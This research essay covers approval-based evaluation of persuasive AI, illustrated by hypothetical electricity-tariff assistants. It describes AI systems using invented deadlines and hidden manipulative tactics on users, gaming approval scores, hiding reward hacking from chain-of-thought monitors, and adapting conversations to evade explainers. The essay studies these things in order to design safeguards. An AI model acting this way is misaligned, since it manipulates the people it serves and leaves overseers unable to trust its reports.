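# Designing disclosure and follow-up protocols for approval-based evaluation of persuasive AI

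## What the evaluation measures and how a persuader could raise its score unfairly

AI persuasion means the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot, to change what people believe or do. Researchers normally measure it by recording a person's opinion or choice before and after a conversation with the system, then comparing the change with the change among people who had an unrelated conversation. In an approval-based evaluation, evaluators also tell the people who were persuaded how the system did it, and ask whether they accept that kind of influence. Nobody has yet published a test of a complete protocol, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on AI persuasion, research on how people react when experimenters admit deceiving them, and studies of consent and regret.

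A hypothetical example shows what the extra question is for. Two AI assistants each try to persuade households to switch to a new electricity tariff. The first, the usage assistant, reads a household's meter data, finds that it uses most of its electricity at night, and argues that a tariff with cheap night-time power would lower the bill. The second, the deadline assistant, says the offer closes on Friday at midnight, though it has no closing date. If each assistant talks to 1,000 households and 300 of them switch, the two systems score equally on the usual measure. Bills arrive monthly, so no household finds out what the new tariff costs until some weeks after agreeing to it.

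### What the size of the effect leaves out

Current AI systems can substantially change what people think and do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved it another 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had each been paid to prepare for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, people could donate to Save the Children from a real £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by less than 7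 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the number of claims it makes. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones; the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up. These are associations, since Hackenburg and colleagues did not assign true and false claims at random. They are still enough to rule out effect size as a test of legitimacy, because a ten-point shift looks the same whether true or false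 claims produced it.

A system can have a large effect without persuading unfairly. In the experiment that *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes, a chatbot shifted opinions while 95.7% of its claims scored above the study's accuracy threshold. An evaluator who penalized systems for large effects would penalize the usage assistant along with the deadline assistant.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that asking people whether the conversation helped them would not fix the problem. In the study, 233 people made hypothetical financial and emotional decisions with an assistant that was either neutral or had hidden instructions to steer them towards a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with the manipulative assistants, against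 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios the figure was around 60%, against 28% or 36% (the paper's results section and abstract disagree). Yet 87% of those who took financial advice from the simpler manipulative assistant found it helpful. So did 79% of those who took it from a more elaborate version, which used psychological tactics including urgency and fabricated information, as the deadline assistant does. The stakes were imaginary, and calling an assistant helpful is weaker than approving of its methods. But these people did not know the assistant's instructions, which an approval-based evaluation discloses before it asks for a judgement.

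### A disputed line, and the idea of asking afterwards

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines persuasion broadly as any intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. Both tariff assistants meet this definition. Sabour and colleagues define persuasion more narrowly, as transparent guidance through argument and ethical appeal. They use "manipulation" for covert influence that serves a hidden objective, often by exploiting the target's biases and emotional weaknesses. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, instead defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. It counts evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments as legitimate, along with appeals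 to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant.

The two definitions lead to the same judgment of the deadline assistant but to different judgments in other cases. An assistant could announce that it was about to play on someone's guilt and then do so. Its influence would be open but might still bypass reason. The volume of claims in the Hackenburg experiments is harder to judge. Thirty-seven claims in fifteen minutes might be plenty of evidence or more than anyone can weigh, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves raise the concern that such a stream could leave people unable to tell what matters. Anthropic concedes that deciding where manipulation begins can get ethically complicated.

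Asking the persuaded person is a way to make progress without first settling the definition, and philosophers tried a version of it fifty years ago when writing about paternalism. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), defined paternalism roughly as interference with a person's liberty for that person's own good. In a passage quoted by Chwang (2009) in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Dworkin described parental restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom, and spoke of "future-oriented consent". Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a full theory on actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her conditions in order to criticise them, and they include the case of a person who would consent afterwards "upon receipt of a relevant piece of information". An approval-based evaluation has nearly the same design,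 with the explanation as the relevant information. By 2009, on Chwang's account, most philosophers regarded subsequent consent as a dead idea. He defended it, but insisted that consent differs from gratitude. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and a scorpion turns out to have crawled into it, you can be glad of the prank and still demand payment for the bag. Similarly, a household may be glad of its cheaper electricity and still object to the invented deadline. This literature gives the evaluation a rationale and a set of objections, but it concerns coercion for someone's benefit and offers arguments rather than data.

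The current text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a similar heuristic. It is a red flag for manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable sharing, or if it expects the person to be upset on learning of the influence. Claude has to predict the person's reaction, whereas an approval-based evaluation collects it. The heuristic treats upset as a warning, but Anthropic does not say that the absence of upset rules out manipulation. An approval score can lead readers to infer both that disapproval is a sign of manipulation and that approval rules it out, but the second inference is much weaker.

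### The protocol in order

The protocol begins with a conversation between a person and the persuader, the AI system whose influence is being evaluated. The evaluators record the person's view or choice before and after.

Next the person reads an explanation of the persuasion method. Whoever writes it is the explainer. The persuader can write a self-explanation, or another person or system can write an independent explanation from the transcript, the persuader's instructions or its logs. Evaluators want the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reasons for the system's behaviour and not just plausible ones. The household would learn from a faithful explanation that the deadline assistant made up the Friday deadline to hurry their decision. The nearest established practice is debriefing, in which researchers tell participants after an experiment what they did to them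 and why. Sabour and colleagues debriefed everyone at the end of their trial, explaining the purpose of the study and the best choice in each scenario.

A comprehension check then tests whether the person understood the explanation. For example, the household might have to say whether the Friday deadline was real. The person gives an approval verdict only after this check, stating whether they accept how the persuader influenced them.

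The steps follow the same order as informed consent in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry defines consent as fully informed when a competent person receives full disclosure, understands it, and then agrees voluntarily. Unlike a patient, who can stop the operation by refusing, a household that disapproves cannot undo the conversation, though it may be able to cancel the contract.

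The evaluators later question the same people again, in rounds called follow-up waves. In the tariff case, sensible times for these would be after the first bill and after the third. The evaluators are looking for regret, which is a later wish that the persuasion had failed or that one had not acted on it. People can express regret in words or by switching back. Some participants will stop answering from one wave to the next, and this loss is called attrition.

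### The score and the ways to inflate it

The last step turns the verdicts into a number. The simplest score is the share of people who approve, but that share means little until the evaluators say under what conditions they asked. So the score is best written as a conditional proportion:

score(*e*, *u*, *t*) = P(approve | explanation *e*, understanding *u*, time *t*)

Here *e* is the explanation people received, *u* is the level of understanding they showed in the comprehension check, and *t* is the time since the conversation. Evaluators estimate the score by dividing the number of people who approve by the number who answer the question, counting only people who meet those three conditions.

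One persuader can therefore have many scores, depending on what people are told before they rate it. Suppose the households that switched after talking to the deadline assistant read that evening that it "helped you reach a timely decision", and 80% approve. If they had instead read that it invented the deadline, and had shown in a test that they understood this, perhaps 30% would have approved. Both figures may be calculated correctly, but they measure approval after different disclosures, and someone who reads only "80% approval" in a report can't tell which disclosure the households received.

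The effect of time on approval is hard to predict. If the new tariff turns out cheap, some households will forgive the invented deadline once the bills come in. If a cold winter pushes bills up, the usage assistant may lose approval even though its argument was good. The influence may also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues went back in September 2026 to people from their first three experiments, five to ten months after the conversations, and found that the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A verdict collected that late would often concern an opinion that the person no longer holds, whereas a tariff contract continues until somebody cancels it. Chwang, discussing people who keep changing their minds, thought it far from obvious which of their opinions should count. The formula does not settle that question either, and only requires evaluators to state when the verdict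 is collected.

Gaming means raising the approval score by any route other than more legitimate persuasion, whether or not the system intends it. There are five main routes:

- The explanation flatters the persuader, so that people approve of a method kinder than the one it used.
- The explanation is accurate but nobody understands it, so that people approve of something they have not grasped.
- The persuasion itself produces the approval, because the conversation that changed a person's mind also changed how that person judges the conversation.
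- The evaluators ask before the consequences show, which for a tariff means before the first bill.
- The unhappy people drop out, and the score covers only those who stayed.

Dropout can raise the score even if no household changes its mind. Suppose 120 of the deadline assistant's 300 households approve at first, a score of 40%. At the next wave, 100 of those 120 reply but only 60 of the other 180 do, and everyone who replies gives the same verdict as before. The score rises to 62.5%.

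Most of these routes depend on something evaluators control, such as the wording of the explanation, the test of understanding, when the question is asked or how hard they try to find people again. Approval that the persuasion itself produces is harder to deal with. There is a faint sign of it in the donation experiment, where people rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about what their conversation partner had done. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the uniformly high marks partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Critics of subsequent consent long ago raised the extreme case of a scientist who gets people's consent by brainwashing them into giving it afterwards. Chwang replied that some causal paths to consent are legitimate and others are not, and that brainwashing fails because it circumvents the subject's rational faculties. He left open how to tell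 the paths apart in general. That is a fair answer in ethics, but it is little help to evaluators, who turned to approval verdicts partly to avoid having to say which influences bypass reason and now need to know this to decide which verdicts to trust.

In practice, evaluators can test the protocol on persuaders whose methods they already know. They can build the usage assistant and the deadline assistant themselves and use the two as reference persuaders. A protocol that gives both the same score has failed, whatever the cause.

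How much the gaming routes matter also depends on how the score is used. When an evaluator only measures a finished system, the score has not shaped that system. The deadline assistant has no tendency to seek out flattering explanations or early questions. If it benefits from them, the fault lies in the evaluators' design, and a better design will remove it. When a developer trains a system on the score, the training rewards whatever raises the score, so the persuader may learn the gaming routes itself. The two uses can overlap. A company that measures twenty versions of an assistant and releases the one with the highest approval is selecting for approval even if it never trains on the score, and the released version may have won because of a weakness in the protocol.

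## Who writes the explanation of the persuasion method

A household that switched tariff after talking to the deadline assistant could receive four different accounts of how the assistant persuaded it. The assistant might write that it "pointed out the time-sensitive nature of the offer". A second AI model, working from the transcript, might report that the assistant mentioned Friday four times and pressed for an answer. A human analyst might notice the same thing, look up the tariff and find that it has no closing date. The evaluators could instead quote the line in the assistant's instructions that told it to create urgency, if there is one. These accounts would probably produce different approval scores for the same conversation.

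| Explainer | What it can see | What it can miss | Its incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The persuader | The conversation, its instructions and perhaps something of its own decision process | Causes it cannot put into words, or has learned to leave out | To look good, if approval affects its training |
| A second AI model | Whatever the evaluators supply, usually the transcript | Motives that leave no trace in the text, and faults it shares with the persuader | None by design, but one company may own both models |
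| A human analyst | The transcript and facts about the outside world | Patterns across thousands of conversations | Depends on who pays |
| A record-based account | The exact instructions, data lookups and any written reasoning | Habits from training that no instruction mentions | None itself, but someone selects the quotations |

Having the persuader explain its own method is the easiest option, but the persuader also has the clearest conflict of interest. It may be the best informed, so the case for using it depends on whether language models can explain their own behaviour faithfully.

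### Whether models explain themselves faithfully

Nobody can look up the true reasons for a model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested explanations indirectly, on the principle that a faithful one should help an outsider predict what the model will do next. They had 18 models make two-way judgements on cases from seven datasets, for example whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explain each answer. Another model, the predictor, then looked at a similar case that differed in one or two details. It guessed how the first model would answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

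gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of a predictor's errors that the explanation removes. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the error falls from 30 points to 20, a gain of 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the explanations helped, but most of the predictors' mistakes remained. Raw accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

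Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one that an unrelated model had written for the same answer. Self-explanations gave a larger gain in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which the researchers take as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage was small even in the GPT-5 family, where it was largest, with a gain of 35.9% from self-explanations and 31.7% from outside explanations. An evaluator who chose outside explanations for their independence would have kept about nine-tenths of the benefit on these tasks.

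Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and gave a preference for not taking active measures as the reason. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An explanation like that could badly mislead an approval-based evaluation, because people would be approving a principle that the system does not follow. Moral dilemmas also had the lowest gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

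*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), raises a more basic objection. It argues that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as any other text and has no access to information about how it reached its answer, so a self-explanation can be highly plausible without being faithful. Self-explanations have an advantage of a few points over outside ones, which counts against the strongest version of this claim, because a model with no access to its own process should do no better than an outside explainer. But so small an advantage is a weak basis for letting a persuader report on itself.

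Wording can also shift what models report about themselves. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models an impossible task, in which a system rejected every data submission for a new reason. The models rated their own strain from 1 to 7 at each step. They also had a tool whose description said it would reset their processing state and relieve strain, though it had no effect on the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, even though none of the 200 runs succeeded. The description alone produced the drop, and an explicit instruction to ignore such language failed to suppress it in at least two of the models. These models were reporting a state, whereas a persuader would be explaining its reasons, so the evidence applies only loosely. Still, if the deadline assistant's instructions call a false deadline a "timely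 reminder", its self-explanation may well use the same term.

How evaluators ask for a self-explanation also matters. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify a text and then edit it just enough to change their own classification. An edit counted as faithful if it did change the model's answer, since the model had then correctly identified what its decision rested on. Larger models did much better. When the researchers first asked the model to name the key evidence for its answer, the edits became smaller and closer to what human annotators considered important, but they changed the model's answer less often. A form with the instruction "name your tactic, then explain how it worked" might similarly produce accounts that readers find convincing but that describe the system less well. Edits were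 generally most faithful when the model did everything within a single dialogue, which suggests asking for the self-explanation in the original conversation rather than a new one.

None of these experiments involved persuasion or gave the model anything to gain by misreporting. Mayne and colleagues say that how this benign setting relates to one where models try to hide their reasoning is an important unanswered question. Their method could be adapted to that second setting, although they tested it on binary judgements and extending the measure to free text is an open problem. Suppose the deadline assistant explains that it "reminded the household of the closing date". A predictor who believes this will expect the assistant to mention closing dates only for tariffs that have them. The evaluators can then run the assistant on twenty tariffs without closing dates and count the deadlines it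 invents.

### When the explanation counts towards the score

Google has published some evidence of what happens when a model's account of itself affects its reward. It concerns reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a model that takes a shortcut will often mention it there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training signal had put pressure on this written reasoning. Over the run, talk of hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where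 the grader could no longer see the written reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

The run was small and had nothing to do with persuasion, but scoring a persuader on its own explanation of its method would create the same kind of pressure. If households read "I invented the deadline" and disapprove, the persuader can raise its approval by no longer inventing deadlines, but it would then persuade fewer households. It can also raise its approval by still inventing them and no longer admitting it, without losing any of those households. Training a system both to persuade and to win approval would therefore favor hiding the tactic. An evaluator looking only at the scores would see approval go up and conclude that the persuasion had become more legitimate.

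The main reply is to reward honesty separately. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) takes this approach. After its main answer, the model writes a report on its own conduct, and training rewards the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer. Mayne and colleagues list this work among several studies suggesting that further training can make models describe internal information more accurately. A persuader trained this way would earn one reward for the conversation and another for a truthful account of it, so it could confess to the deadline without losing any reward.

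The separation is hard to keep in an approval-based evaluation, because the household reads the account and the household's verdict is the score. If that verdict feeds back into training, the model is again penalized for confessing. A developer could use the verdict to train only the model's behavior in the conversation and an honesty grade to train only its account, but what the model learns about pleasing readers in one may carry over to the other. Somebody also has to grade the account's honesty. A grader can easily check against the tariff whether the offer closes on Friday, but it is much harder to judge whether the assistant mentioned Friday out of concern for the household. A grader who could reliably judge that would hardly need the confession, so confessions are best treated as a supplement to an independent explanation. They would be most useful for reporting things that a grader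 can verify once told about them.

### An experiment that disclosed the persuader's plan

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test so far of telling people how an AI is trying to influence them. In the experiment, 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about, such as overwork or whether to trust companies with their data. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to push them towards a harmful view without revealing this aim. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan, choosing at most one of 17 manipulative tactics, such as flattery, scarcity or an appeal to authority, and at most one of five hidden incentives.

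For 238 of these people, an interface called DISARM turned the plans into disclosures. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest message. From then on, each manipulative reply carried a small tag for emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be affecting the reader, and the incentive behind it. A summary counted the tactics across the conversation and described what a healthier assistant would have done. The other 250 people talked to the same chatbot without DISARM.

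People without disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale. Those with disclosures moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People's confidence in their final view rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the disclosures did not make them less sure of themselves. People with disclosures had less trust in the chatbot's good intentions (3.51 versus 5.02 on a scale from 1 to 7) and rated it as less ethical (2.81 versus 4.59).

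Smith and colleagues then debriefed everyone. They revealed the chatbot's hidden incentive and said they had told it to manipulate people, then asked everyone to rate the advice again.

| Rating of the advice (1 to 7) | No disclosures: before debrief | No disclosures: after | Disclosures: before debrief | Disclosures: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
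| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The group without disclosures resembles an approval-based evaluation, because its members learned of the manipulation only after it had worked on them. The debrief lowered their opinion of the advice, but they still rated it more favorably than the other group did on all five ratings. Even after learning that the chatbot's makers had set it up to mislead them, they rated its helpfulness slightly above the midpoint of the scale. A true explanation given afterwards may therefore leave people with some of their good impression of the persuader. The comparison cannot show that timing caused the difference, since the disclosure group had also received far more detail. A rating of advice is also not an approval verdict. The researchers asked a question closer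 to one, whether the hidden incentive was morally wrong, but did not report the answers.

People in the disclosure group challenged the chatbot's intentions in only 4.6% of their 1,927 messages, even though they could see tags about manipulation. In 40.5% they carried on with the conversation, and in 28.4% they argued with the substance of what the chatbot said. If an explainer leaves out why the persuader acted as it did, few readers are likely to ask.

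The experiment also gives some guidance on how to present an explanation. Twelve volunteers tried an early version with a permanent side panel that listed every tactic with excerpts. They found it overwhelming and rarely used it. They preferred a short tag next to the message, with the phrase highlighted and more detail available on request, so Smith and colleagues built the final version in layers. The evidence for this design is thin. The volunteers came from the researchers' own networks, and all of them had or were studying for a degree. The main experiment tested the tags, explanations and summary together, so it is not yet known which of them produced the effect.

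### Why the researchers used the chatbot's own plan

Outside a laboratory, the people writing the explanation will often have no plan to consult. Smith and colleagues first tried to do without it. Two of them independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies, and they had an AI classifier label replies as well. They then compared the labels using kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts luck:

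κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two raters each find a scare tactic in half of 100 replies, they would agree on about 50 replies by chance. If they agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

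The two researchers agreed with each other at kappas between .352 and .486, close to this example. The classifier agreed with them at kappas between .010 and .106, which in the same example would mean agreeing on 51 to 55 replies out of 100, where guessing gives 50. The researchers abandoned this approach and took the labels directly from the chatbot's plan.

This is a problem for independent explanations that rest on the transcript alone, and the human figures are as troubling as the classifier's. The annotators had helped design the study and still often disagreed about what the chatbot was doing. Practice might reduce some of this disagreement. After refining a codebook on 30 conversations, three members of the same team agreed well (.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure) when they classified how users had replied. But a user's objection is visible in the text, while naming a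 persuader's tactic often means guessing at a purpose. Disagreement should be less of a problem for explanations that stick to checkable facts. Two analysts might disagree about whether the Friday deadline counts as scarcity or social pressure, but both could establish that it was false.

Using the plan solved the labelling problem but did not prove that the tags were faithful. In the interviews, no volunteer rejected a tag outright, and several thought the tags matched what they had already sensed, but this is evidence only that the tags were plausible. The chatbot also wrote the plan itself, so DISARM's explanations are partly self-explanations. However, it wrote the plan before acting and had no reason to disguise it, since nobody was scoring it on approval. If a developer trained a persuader on verdicts that followed disclosures like these, the plan would come under the same pressure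 as the written reasoning in Google's run. The persuader might learn to plan a "friendly reminder" and then write the same false deadline.

### What a second model or a human analyst can add

A second AI model becomes much more useful when it can see more than the conversation. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a model checking OpenAI's o3-mini for reward hacking in programming tasks could be far more effective when it read o3-mini's chain of thought than when it saw only o3-mini's actions and outputs. GPT-4o worked well as the checker even though it is weaker than o3-mini. Shortcuts in code are easier to verify than manipulation, and the checker did not have to explain anything to a member of the public, but the result suggests that evaluators should worry more about what the explainer can see than about how capable it is.

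A second model may share the persuader's blind spots. If both were trained on similar text and similar feedback from human raters, both may classify "you wouldn't want to miss out" as ordinary friendliness. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favour their own output, so a copy of the persuader would be a particularly poor choice. When Mayne's team compared explainers, they took the outside explanations from a different model family. Evaluators could do the same, and also test the explainer on reference persuaders whose tactics they had chosen themselves. It is still unknown how often two models from different developers miss the same manipulation.

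An AI explainer can also persuade, so readers' reactions are a poor guide to whether its explanation is true. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive AI explanations can persuade people more than accurate ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite further studies in which people often found models' self-explanations convincing when the answer was wrong. Those explanations concerned factual questions or predictions, and people might be more suspicious of an explanation of a persuasion method. But if the effect carries over, a false explanation could leave a household feeling better informed than a true one would. Evaluators who chose between explainers by asking readers which account was clearer or more satisfying could then select the deceptive one.

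A human analyst is less likely to share a model's habits and can telephone the electricity company to check a claim. But Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims in a typical AI conversation, so a thousand households would hear about 37,000. At a minute per claim, checking them would take more than 600 hours. Analysts will therefore have to work from samples, and could easily miss a tactic that the persuader uses only on, say, recently bereaved customers. Their independence also depends on who employs them. An analyst on the staff of the company that sells the persuader may favour kind wording just as the persuader would, even without being trained to.

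### Instructions and logs

Quoting the record avoids arguments about interpretation. If the deadline assistant's instructions contain the words "create urgency", the household can read them, and at least one experiment has already quoted a chatbot's instructions to its users. But many systems can manipulate people without such an instruction. Smith and colleagues note earlier findings that models told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority on their own. They add that a model can pick up a tendency to steer people during training, without any explicit instruction. The deadline assistant's instructions might consist of "help customers switch to the new tariff", in which case the household would learn nothing about the deadline from an accurate quotation.

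Logs can fill part of that gap, but some are more trustworthy than others. A log of data lookups doesn't depend on the persuader being honest. If it shows that the assistant retrieved the tariff's terms, that they contained no closing date, and that its next message announced a Friday closing date, an explainer can report that the assistant had the correct information and contradicted it. A log of written reasoning might also reveal why, but the persuader writes it and training can distort it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents at Anthropic similar to Google's run. It warns that a misleading chain of thought might lead people to mistake bad behaviour for an accident.

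Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This could make approval scores harder to compare between models. If next year's persuader writes down less of its reasoning, explanations based on its logs will contain fewer embarrassing details, and its approval score could rise even if it treats people no better.

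Few households could make sense of raw logs, so somebody has to explain them. Herrewijnen and colleagues see this as a good use for language models, but warn that the models can leave out causal claims, over-interpret them or invent new ones. They recommend a fixed output format and a separate verification step. So a second model or a human analyst with better access will usually write the record-based account.

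### What each arrangement does to gaming

Self-explanation leaves the most room for gaming, because one system controls both the method and its description. Training on approval is the most obvious danger, but a company that uses the score only to choose which version to release may still pick the one that describes itself in the mildest terms. Rewarding honesty separately would help to the extent that the grader can catch omissions. It would also help not to use the household's verdict to train the system's explanations.

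When a second model writes the explanation from transcripts, the persuader no longer describes its own methods, but it can learn to produce conversations that the explainer describes favourably. For example, it might replace "The offer closes on Friday", which a decent explainer might check, with "A lot of your neighbours are deciding this week", which creates much the same pressure but is harder to verify. Some of this adaptation would be progress, since a persuader that gives up outright lies has become more legitimate. The rest would be a search for tactics that the explainer does not recognise, and there are probably plenty, judging by the kappa figures. Evaluators can make this search harder by changing explainers between rounds and keeping at least one that the developer never uses in training.

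Human analysts are too slow and expensive to write explanations for every training conversation, so a persuader would get fewer chances to learn the analysts' weaknesses. Pressure from their employer is the more likely problem. If the explanation is drawn from records instead, the operator rather than the persuader has the opportunity to distort it. A company that knows evaluators will quote its instructions can delete "create urgency" and train the same behaviour into the model, which leaves evaluators no written instruction to quote.

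On present evidence, the most defensible arrangement is an independent explainer from a different developer, with access to the instructions and the lookup logs. Evaluators would test it on reference persuaders before it explained anything to the public. Nobody has tried this combination with approval verdicts. The persuader could still write its own explanation for the evaluators but not the household. That explanation might mention something the independent explainer had missed, and the persuader would have less to gain by leaving out the deadline, since no verdict would depend on what it wrote.

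## What the explanation says and how much detail it gives

An explainer with the deadline assistant's instructions and lookup logs could write several pages about a single conversation. Most households would read a few paragraphs at best, so somebody has to choose what goes in. An explanation can cover up to five things, each more revealing than the one before:

1. that an AI was involved
2. what the AI was trying to get the person to do
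3. which methods it used
4. what it got wrong or left out
5. how methods like these affect people in general

Suppose a household has switched tariff after talking to the deadline assistant. A short explanation might cover only the AI's involvement and its aim:

> You chatted with an AI system. The company had set it up to persuade customers to switch to the new tariff.

A medium version adds the method:

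> You chatted with an AI system that the company had set up to persuade customers to switch to the new tariff. It encouraged you to decide soon and told you four times that the offer would close on Friday at midnight.

A full version adds the errors and omissions, and a sentence on the general effect:

> You chatted with an AI assistant that the company had set up to persuade customers to switch to the new tariff. The assistant told you four times that the offer would close on Friday at midnight. That was false. The offer has no closing date, and the assistant had already looked up the terms. It also did not mention that daytime electricity costs more on the new tariff. People who believe an offer is about to end often decide before they have compared it with others.

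All three versions are accurate. The medium version is the riskiest because it describes the deadline without revealing that it was false. A household that still believes in the deadline will read this version as a description of good service. The same text could describe an honest assistant selling an offer that really did close on Friday, so evaluators who stopped at the medium version could not tell the two assistants apart.

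### What an AI label adds, and what the aim adds

Disclosure rules for chatbots often require only that people be told they are talking to an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know this since August 2, 2026. In the week before it took effect, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr ran the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. The experiment tested whether knowing this changes anything, and whether also knowing the AI's purpose helps.

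The researchers had 1,500 adults in the UK chat with the same chatbot for two to six rounds. In each chat, the chatbot promoted one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The control group saw no disclosure. The label group saw a card before the chat saying they would be talking to an AI, and a banner repeated this during the chat. The intent group's card carried the same label, but also warned that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", gave the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the one not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The card added that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinions. The chatbot had no information about which card a person had seen.

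People in the control group moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those in the label group moved 13.1 points, and a statistical test ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label gave people little new information, since at least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI. In the control group, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label. People in the intent group moved only 6.3 points, about half as far, and the estimated reduction appeared on all 60 policies.

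The fuller card also changed how people judged the persuasion. Compared with the label group, the intent group rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a 7-point scale, and the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable. They wanted somewhat stronger penalties for the campaign, though they were not significantly angrier.

The acceptability rating is close to an approval verdict, since it includes agreement with the statement "This is an acceptable campaign approach." The card changed this rating only modestly. Someone in the intent group who was initially neutral on the policy would still have rated the campaign's methods at about 4.5, above the midpoint of 4, despite reading that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose. Prior opinion had roughly twice the effect of the card. A person who fully supported the policy from the start rated the methods about 0.7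 points more acceptable than a neutral person did. So a persuader could raise its approval score just by arguing for things people already like.

The experiment is a limited guide for evaluators because people read the card before the conversation and could argue back during it. In the intent group, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at some point, against about 7% of the others. In an approval-based evaluation, the household reads the explanation after it has switched, when it may have a choice to defend. Its verdict could therefore be milder than this experiment suggests, but it could also be harsher, because people who learn afterwards that a system misled them may feel tricked in a way that forewarned people do not.

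The other limit is that the card presented the aim, the method and the concealment instruction together, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot separate their effects. The three may have had opposing effects, since a promise of facts and expert opinions sounds reassuring and an order to conceal sounds bad. The concealment instruction may have caused most of the overall effect, in which case the same disclosure would have a much smaller effect for a persuader that is open about its aim. To find out, evaluators would need a separate group for each element.

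### Naming the falsehood

The card in that experiment described the chatbot's approach in general terms and did not identify any false claim. Research on debriefing covers explanations that do. In these studies the experimenters planted the falsehood themselves, so they knew exactly what to correct. They mostly measured whether people stopped believing it, not whether people approved of what the experimenters had done. But belief can affect approval, because a household that still half-believes in the Friday deadline is judging the assistant as if it had passed on a useful fact.

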